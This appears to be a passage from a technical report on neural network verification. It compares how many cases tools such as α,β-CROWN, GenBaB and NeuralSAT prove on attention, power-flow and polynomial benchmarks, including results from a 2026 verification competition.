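Shi and colleagues got mixed results on three single-layer attention networks. They took the networks from Wei and colleagues, who had published bounds for softmax, and tried to verify each one on 500 digit images.

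| Network | Wei and colleagues | Tuned bounds | With splits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the large network, the tuned bounds alone did worse than the older method. Adding splitting made up the difference but left more than half of the cases unresolved. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the products separately from that of the other operations.

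The power-flow benchmark has physical constraints that contain products, squares and sines. An attack found a counterexample for one of its 23 cases, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the same verifier proved 16. When it split only ReLUs, it proved 18 with its standard rule for choosing which ones to split and 21 with GenBaB's rule, so at most one of the six additional proofs needed a split on anything other than a ReLU.

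### Results from 2026

The 2026 verification competition included a version of the power-flow benchmark with 69 cases on nine networks. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, placed first among 13 tools, according to Ladner and colleagues. A deliberately simple entry, which runs an attack and then computes plain and tuned linear bounds without splitting, placed ninth. The ranking adds up scores over all benchmarks, most of which contain no products of two varying quantities, so it gives little evidence about how much splitting on factors helps.

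The competition also introduced a new property format that allows nonlinear operations. A verifier may now have to handle a product in the property even if the network has none.

Troxell and colleagues provide a harder test of products, in which every property is known to be true. In their 22 polynomial networks, the input lies close to a curved decision boundary. With 600 seconds per case and no graphics processor, α,β-CROWN proved 16 and NeuralSAT 11. PyRAT proved none, and Marabou and nnenum do not support these networks. On 35 attention networks from the same collection, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both proved every case.
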